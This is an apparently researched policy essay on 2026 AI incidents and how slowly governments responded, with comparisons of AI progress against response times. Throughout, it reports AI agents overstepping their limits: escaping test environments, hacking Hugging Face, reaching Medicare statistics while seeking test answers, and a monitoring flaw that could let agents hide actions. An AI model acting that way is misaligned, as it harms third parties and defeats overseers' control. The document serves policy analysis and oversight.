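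The August safeguards did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet, which the company repaired before it restarted training. OpenAI could do this in eleven days because it already had skilled engineers and very capable models to help them. A government agency that had to recruit such people would have needed more than eleven days just to advertise the posts.

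Anthropic began checking its own tests in July because of OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, nine days after the disclosure, it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside partner's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Prompt disclosure by one company can therefore help another detect its own incidents sooner.

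Anthropic had also moved people quickly earlier in the year. From April it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met their goals. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. The effort is good evidence that a company can shorten the building stage when it already employs people with roughly the right skills. But Anthropic concedes that it overlooked tests, especially those that partners ran, which is where the July incidents came from.

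### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to unpublished statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was looking for answers during a test and did not reach personal health records. The company discovered the access only when it reviewed earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack in July.

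OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used documents that became public in November. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at an address listed for the general public, and officials saw the message the next day. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the access and at least another 29 to tell the government.

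The first delay is partly due to the enormous records that had to be searched. The second is harder to excuse, because sending an email needs no equipment and little preparation. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised to notify victims immediately and said it was better to tell them even with partial information. He also said OpenAI would support laws that make such reports mandatory. Australia's government set up a task force to investigate.

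A company has some reason to check its facts before it alarms a foreign government. OpenAI had a lot to check, since by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Still, a short provisional warning in August would have given Australian officials four more weeks to look for damage.

| Case | Detection | Containment | Disclosure | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
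| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Within 78 minutes | 78 minutes after release | Same day; full analysis after 18 days | About 99 percent of sensors online by day ten |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Within three days | One to two days after the rollback began | Detailed account a week after release | OpenAI promised changes to training |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nine days after the attack began | Started within hours of the alert; last model version shut down on 29 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Further escape in September |
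| Medicare, 2026 | Up to 55 days | General restrictions in July, before OpenAI knew of the access | At least 29 days after detection | Review of tests back to November 2025 |

### Whether companies can fill the gap

The case for relying on companies is strongest when the danger comes from a product they still control. In the water utilities example, the developer could cancel the release the same afternoon it heard from the testers, without a court case or a vote. Even the Commerce Department's June 2026 order depended on Anthropic to switch off its models.

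But a company that holds back its system gives the utilities little extra time if a competitor releases a similar one. Every developer with such a system would have to wait the ten months or so that the engineers need.

Pauses of that length are expensive for a company whose rivals keep working. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The revised policy dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had made more such commitments than most developers, so a government would be unwise to plan on companies pausing alone.

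Anthropic replies that a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, and cites the work it paused over the summer. But it says that slowing the whole industry requires companies and governments to coordinate and check on one another, because otherwise the least careful developer gains an advantage. It also says it wants a lawful and verifiable way to do this as soon as possible. The argument explains the revised pledge fairly well, but in making it Anthropic concedes that voluntary action by single companies is not enough.

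The summer's pauses count against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. OpenAI stopped valuable training twice, and Anthropic paused part of its work even after weakening its formal commitment. But the pauses with a published length lasted 11 and 14 days and covered only particular kinds of work. They are evidence that companies will accept delays of a few weeks after an embarrassing incident. No leading developer is yet known to have stopped for most of a year while others carried on.

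### Checking the repairs

Governments also need to know whether a company's repair works, and outsiders have had little chance to find out. Wijk and his two colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They focused on events between 7 and 13 July, and their remit did not include OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The three say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise, and that they took no payment for the assessment.

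Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong, an online forum, objected to these limits. Some thought the investigators should also have covered the earlier and later break-ins at OpenAI. One argued that a report shouldn't be called independent when the company under investigation can edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first visit proved too short. The investigators saw the exercise as an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unedited records.

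Both sides can be right. The team learned far more than the public could have learned from OpenAI's own account, and its findings were unflattering to the company. But it investigated what the agents did, so it could not tell a government whether the same thing would happen again.

METR wants fuller investigations that test whether a developer's fixes address the causes of an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months. The agents' behaviour may also be harder to fix than the systems that contain them. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and called the science unsettled.

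OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. It said its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. The day before, METR and Redwood had published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems, which described a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

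## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

METR and Redwood could inspect OpenAI's systems only because OpenAI let them. A law could give outsiders the right to inspect AI companies' systems. But by early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Congress had not passed such a law or any other statute on the safety of the most advanced AI models. By comparison, President Bush signed the bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed, and the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

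Governments did respond in other ways. The table separates proposals, voluntary agreements, investigations and laws from working capacity, meaning people and equipment that can already do something about the danger.

| Date | Measure | Kind | Under way before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's frontier AI law takes effect | Enacted law | Yes |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Yes |
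| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Yes |
| 2 August | European Union can enforce its rules for general-purpose AI | Enacted law | Yes |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary agreement | No |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission confirms a probe of AI developers | Investigation | Yes |
| By November | House Democrats ask five developers to report incidents within 48 hours | Investigation | No |
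| November | AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House | Working capacity, on a small scale | No |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Enacted law | Yes |

Six of the nine measures were under way before the public knew about the attack, so their dates make the response look faster than it was. The caucus is the only measure in the table that adds new working capacity, and it is modest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus started with more than two dozen members, who plan to act as a rapid-response group. When an AI system malfunctions, they will ask their contacts in industry and government what went wrong and advise Congress. They will not have their own inspectors or laboratories.

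### Two bills in two days

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. As with the Patriot Act, legislators could move quickly because they had already written the clauses.

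The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical means to cut off users or shut a system down completely, and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Defying such an order could cost the company $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

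Homeland Security could use this power only after deciding that an incident had occurred. An incident need not hurt anyone, because the definition includes a system that hides its actions from monitors or interferes with a shutdown. But the definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a hacking test of unreleased OpenAI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover such a case. A lawyer could argue that it would, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of its test environment. The exemption for other structured testing has no such condition, however, so the bill might not cover the incident its supporters cite most often.

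Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates its introduction to June, but the bill's history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists 23 July. The June date probably comes from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two published for comment on 4 June, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

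The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors every year to check that they follow them. Licensed organisations would also assess the safeguards of the very largest developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill would let officials act before an incident and would clearly cover models that a company uses only internally.

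If Congress had passed both bills on the day their sponsors introduced them, Homeland Security would have had until 21 October to write its shutdown rules, and the Commerce Department until 19 January 2027 to write the minimum requirements for developers' plans. Developers would have had until July 2027 to publish the plans and hire auditors. Only the emergency orders could have come sooner. Even with an instant decision, preparations could have taken up to another year, while the utilities in the earlier example would also be waiting for their new equipment.

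Congress did not come close to deciding immediately. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that his "AI Kill Switch" bill had to pass before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a markup in September, a committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which suggests that even a sponsor thought the July text did not fully address the July attack.

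### From the September appeals to the White House Accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. This gave legislators an unusual opportunity, because they usually have to overcome an industry's opposition to regulate it. But the executives could agree that AI should advance more slowly without supporting any particular bill.

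President Trump replied two days later by calling the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had already said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. On 15 September he said companies could regulate themselves and the United States would lose its lead over China if there were a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House had only that week left before its members went home to campaign.

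Some senators still tried to act. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An external auditor will examine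 both, and an independent committee of the company's board will make sure that any problems found are fixed. The accord also asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for a government. It needed no vote, and it continued an existing policy. Just before the June draft appeared, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models, according to ArcaMax. But the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. The companies have promised to meet regularly to work out standards, so part of the building stage had only begun when they signed. The accord also sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

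An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The investigation may produce evidence or penalties, but opening it did not require any developer to change its safeguards.

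### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members do not take their seats until January 2027. Until then the old Congress can still pass laws in a lame-duck session, and Lieu wanted it to pass the Kill Switch Act. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

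Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her new outline would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. It would also require developers to disclose and audit their use of AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

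A larger majority alone will not be enough to pass a law. The National Law Review points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. They would need eleven to override a veto by Trump, who remains in office until January 2029. Hearings and demands for documents are likely to come first, according to the Review. Committee leaders had already asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

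There were some signs of wider agreement. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, but he opposed a proposal by Democrat John Hickenlooper for a separate Senate committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that some incoming Democratic chairmen had not endorsed the idea either. Hickenlooper said his party had formed a working group on AI three years earlier, but admitted, "There’s a perception that we haven’t done anything."

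### Laws that were already coming

American states and the European Union had more binding law in place than Congress did, but they had prepared it before the incidents. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to *United States*, Tam's guide for companies that develop or use AI. Those duties already applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but only from 2028. Connecticut has narrower rules on whistleblowers and on reporting risks inside companies.

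Not every state had been moving towards stricter AI rules. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that drops many important safety and testing requirements, according to the privacy group EPIC (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Most state legislatures finish their yearly sessions before July, so they had little chance to respond to the attack with a new law. Their inaction in the autumn is therefore weak evidence about how they will react.

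The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing rules on general-purpose AI models. That date fell less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure by coincidence. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that the act covers an attack like the one in July.

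Europe's case still shows an advantage of having a law before it seems urgent. Because legislators had set the date for the Commission's powers to begin two years in advance, the Commission had time to hire staff and write guidance, and a regulator with legal powers was in place soon after the attack. However, the Commission has yet to prove that it can use these powers well.

### Whether the July attack was a warning shot

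A frightening incident works as a warning only if it is timely, people who can act notice it, and they understand it as evidence of a larger danger. People who write about warning shots often assume that such an incident will produce a response even when these conditions aren't met.

Within two days of the July attack, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), and Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire". By September, members of both parties had proposed further bills in response to the attack.

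They did not all understand the attack in the same way. One interpretation is that a single company failed by running a dangerous test in a badly sealed environment. The remedy would then be better containment, which OpenAI could arrange itself. Another is that the attack is evidence that capable agents will do harmful things nobody asked for and that stronger agents will be harder to contain, which would call for oversight of every developer. The facts fit both interpretations, but the second depends on a prediction about future systems that a sceptic can reasonably question. Johnson thought that warnings about human extinction were overstated, and the events of July could not have disproved that view.

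Whether the warning came early enough depends on how soon the next danger arrives and how long the response takes. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act in the middle of 2027, the first audits could be due as late as the middle of 2028, two years after the attack. On that schedule, the warning would have been early enough only for dangers that arrive at least two years after the attack. An emergency power to shut models down could be ready sooner, so the attack may have left enough time to prepare that power even if it left too little to set up an inspectorate.

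### Why Congress was slow

One explanation is that the July attack did little harm that voters could see. Nobody died, and most people lost nothing. This seems to conflict with an exit poll, cited by Crowell & Moring, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the poll combined the two issues, so it doesn't show how many voters were concerned about AI itself. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity bills.

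Congress did act on electricity. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that on 3 December Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy projects and makes new data centres pay for the extra power they need. The law had support from both parties and the president, and it dealt with a cost that voters could see on their bills. This fits the explanation about visible harm well. It also shows that Congress could pass legislation about AI in the autumn of 2026.

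Trump's opposition to binding safety rules is at least as important, and it began before the attack. In February the White House told Utah's legislature that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on AI safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In September Trump said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June order against Anthropic gives that claim some support, though the order's legal basis was uncertain.

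The president's position also reversed the usual roles of Congress and the executive. In 2001 and 2008 the executive asked for new powers and sent Congress a draft to debate. In 2026 legislators offered the executive powers it said it did not need, and they had no White House safety bill to unite behind.

Members of Congress disagreed on most questions about how to regulate AI. Lieu wanted Homeland Security to control shutdowns, Trahan preferred the Commerce Department, and Kennedy would leave them to companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency existed. People who agreed that Congress should act were still divided over state laws. Such disagreement is normal early in lawmaking, and presidents often help end it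 by choosing a version they will sign.

The election calendar explains the lack of progress on the safety bills in September better than it does in November. The House was away for most of the time between the July disclosure and the election, so a quick vote was unlikely whatever members thought. When it returned after the election, the permitting bill advanced but the safety bills still did not. Democrats may also have had a new reason to wait, since from January they could pass a House bill closer to what they wanted.

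Fear of losing to China had a more mixed effect than Johnson's remarks suggest. It is a reason to oppose a moratorium, but a much weaker reason to oppose incident reports or audits, which would slow American companies only slightly. It can even speed up legislation. On 29 October the New York Times reported suspicions of Chinese espionage connected with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. About five weeks later, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include in the annual defence bill three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

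The chip bills had not become law by early December, but they are the best comparison with the safety bills because both went before much the same Congress and president. Legislators had worked on the chip bills' texts for months, a scandal drew attention to the subject, and the bills could be attached to the defence bill, which passes both chambers every year. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied against a similar measure, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. That is another sign of how much White House opposition matters. The scandal probably helped the new bills get further. The safety bills also had texts and an alarming event, but congressional leaders did not agree on them, and no foreign rival would bear their costs.

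Presidential opposition and the lack of visible harm seem to explain most of the delay. The president's opposition made disagreements harder to settle, and because there was little visible harm, few legislators expected voters to blame them for waiting. But all five conditions were present at once, so we can't tell from the events of 2026 how quickly Congress would have acted if any one of them had been absent.

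### The case for restraint

Congress may also have been right not to pass these bills in the summer. OpenAI had contained the July attack and paused some of its training before any legislator could have forced it to. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state duties before the federal rules replacing them were ready. After more than three months of criticism, Trahan had a version that avoids this problem. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first so that Congress could write some of them into law. This approach might produce better rules than legislators could draft in two weeks.

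This defence works best for the detailed parts of the bills, such as the licensing of auditors. It is less convincing for a simple duty to report incidents, which would have been cheap and would probably have stayed in place even if the government had later changed its mind about the rest. OpenAI, which took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, has since said it would support such a duty. Holding off on legislation was also no reason for the government to delay hiring and training people to test AI systems, since they would be useful under any of the proposed laws.

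A few months is little time in which to judge the government's response. President Clinton took a year to get a terrorism law after the Oklahoma City bombing, and a similar delay here would put a safety law in the summer of 2027. The episode also concerns only one country, whose president is unusually hostile to AI regulation, and officials may have done useful work that they have not made public. Most importantly, the attack killed nobody. The episode is fairly good evidence that an alarming incident need not speed up Congress, but we cannot infer from it what Congress would do after an AI system caused a disaster. After the elections, the National Law Review still thought that comprehensive legislation might stay out of reach "absent a major AI incident".

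## How AI progress compares with response times

A year's delay in passing a safety law matters more if AI systems improve a lot during that year. We can compare AI progress with response times by counting the months AI abilities take to double on some measure and the months a response takes to start working.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, which also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI system attempt each task six times. The system usually succeeds at tasks that take people a few minutes and fails at those that take days, so METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time people take. The *50 percent time horizon* is the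 task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are tidier than most real work, because each is self-contained and a computer can check the result. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who already knew the code would often be quicker.

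*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more tasks and found a similar doubling time, 196 days, over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80 percent success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

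These estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In January, METR's new set of tasks lowered one GPT-4 model's horizon by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made progress since 2023 look faster although the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the newest systems couldn't do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks.

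### Growth during a response

If a response takes $L$ months and the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then by the time the response works the horizon has grown by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

A one-year response with a four-month doubling time spans three doublings, so the horizon grows eightfold.

| Length of response | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
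| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |

The formula holds only if the trend continues, and it doesn't measure danger. A system with eight times the horizon won't necessarily do eight times the damage. The longer horizon might add no danger until the system can complete a particular kind of attack from start to finish.

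Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best systems covered most of that easier range between May 2024, when GPT-4o was released with a horizon of about 5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. The 89-day estimate may therefore exaggerate how fast the underlying ability was rising.

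Progress may also have sped up since then. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that by October Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the horizon's doubling time fell from four months to two as a result, the horizon would grow 64-fold, instead of eightfold, during a response that took a year.

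Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was sure faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR also warned that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may overstate the real improvement.

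### If AI does the research

If AI systems did all the research, each improvement would also give the developer more or better researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works out how fast this feedback loop might run. The paper uses the amount of computing power needed to train a system of a given ability as its measure of software quality, and that quality now doubles about every 4.5 months. On its central estimates, each doubling after full automation would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. The second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings would take

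$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

At today's steady pace, training efficiency would double fewer than four times in 17 months, growing about 14-fold. With the feedback loop, it would double nine times in the same period, growing 512-fold. Progress would by then be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. These gains in training efficiency can't be converted directly into time horizons.

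The loop fades unless extra research effort outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper draws on estimates for three fields of AI research, and in two of them the uncertainty range includes values at which the loop would fade. The calculation also leaves out the time taken by training runs, which can last three months or more, and shortages of computing power for experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings persuaded him that AI will take over AI research sooner than he had thought. They changed his mind less about whether a runaway acceleration would follow, because computing power could still become a bottleneck.

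### If progress is slower than the tests suggest

The best evidence for slower progress comes from work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how often their models complete real research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, Google's models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes and OpenAI's could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

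METR's own results support part of this argument. METR had already found that AI does worse on messier tasks. In the November update, it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

A 33-fold difference is only about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI completes research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. If OpenAI's 16-minute figure also doubled every four months from October 2026, it would reach only about eight and a half hours by then. Naam's evidence of slower growth would make it shorter still. On this view governments have considerably more time, though they could still waste that time by starting late.

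The slower view is more reassuring about some dangers than others. Choosing a promising research direction takes judgement, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. A hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, and can try again if it hasn't. Hacking is therefore closer to METR's tasks than to a researcher's normal work, and an attacker who can make a hundred attempts has little need for 80 percent reliability. The July attack on Hugging Face also took place on a real company's systems. The water utilities in the earlier example would be unwise to count on all of the extra 20 months.

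### How long five responses take

When the most capable systems run only on their developers' servers, the wait before anyone can download an equally capable one gives some warning. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at four months in May 2026. That is an overall average, and a developer of open models could catch up sooner in one skill, such as hacking. Governments that see a system before its release get extra time. Four months is a useful benchmark for the responses below. The floors in the table are rough estimates based on the nearest past cases, and the last column assumes a four-month doubling time.

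| Response | Longest stage | What a crisis could shorten | Estimated floor | Growth in the horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to a model on a company's servers | Recognition | The decision, to about a day | Hours to days | Almost none |
| Patching critical software | Building: testing and installing the patch | The decision, and some of the testing | 1 to 3 months for most systems | 1.2 to 1.7 times |
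| Hiring and equipping government evaluators | Building | Approval of posts, pay and purchases | 6 to 12 months | 2.8 to 8 times |
| Securing model weights against theft by states | Building | Funding, and help from intelligence agencies | 2 years or more | At least 64 times |
| Verifying an international agreement | Decision, then building | Willingness to negotiate | 2 years or more | At least 64 times |

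The estimate for restricting access rests mainly on the June order against Anthropic, and it doesn't apply once people have downloaded the weights.

Software companies can often write a patch within days, but their customers take longer to install it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. A few systems take far longer. After researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j in December 2021, a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more. A crisis could push the most important operators to patch faster, but they can't simply restart machines that control pumps or turbines during a working day.

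Britain's experience with setting up an evaluator is encouraging. Its government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, and the institute that grew out of it published its first test results on leading models 13 months later, in May 2024. The estimated floor is only a little lower than that because the prime minister backed the project. Evaluators also have to keep improving their tests. METR said in January 2026 that it was giving priority to tests for very strong models, and it published the new set almost ten months later. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown more than fivefold in that time. METR was also doing other work, so it could presumably have published the tests sooner in a crisis.

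Protecting weights from a capable foreign intelligence service requires changes to hardware, buildings and staff vetting as well as software. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that defence against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over the coming years. Two years is therefore an optimistic estimate of the time needed, though a company that had already started would need less.

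Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal by the time AI doubled the pace of the company's research progress, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached that point. After METR's report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Faster progress brings a deadline tied to capability closer without making new secure hardware arrive any sooner.

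The time needed to set up verification varies widely between arms control treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles in December 1987, and inspectors were at work by July 1988. Their job was fairly simple because missiles are large and can be counted. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, with plans for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. A quarter of a century later, just over 300 were ready and the treaty was still not in force. An AI agreement might have to verify what computers are calculating without exposing company secrets, and researchers are still developing methods for that. Funding this research before governments agree to negotiate would keep it from delaying an agreement.

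Only the first response fits comfortably within a four-month lead time, though patching fits for most systems. Real emergencies may also require several responses at once. In the tentative ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system call for up to 12 capabilities that have no substitute. If that is right, the whole response would fail if any one of them were missing, and it could not work until the slowest was ready. The team recommends deciding in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis, a step that takes few resources.

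### Gradual rises and sudden jumps

When AI improves steadily, planners can use the growth formula in reverse to choose a signpost. If a danger begins at horizon $H$, a response that takes $L$ months has to start when the horizon reaches

$$H \times 2^{-L/d}$$

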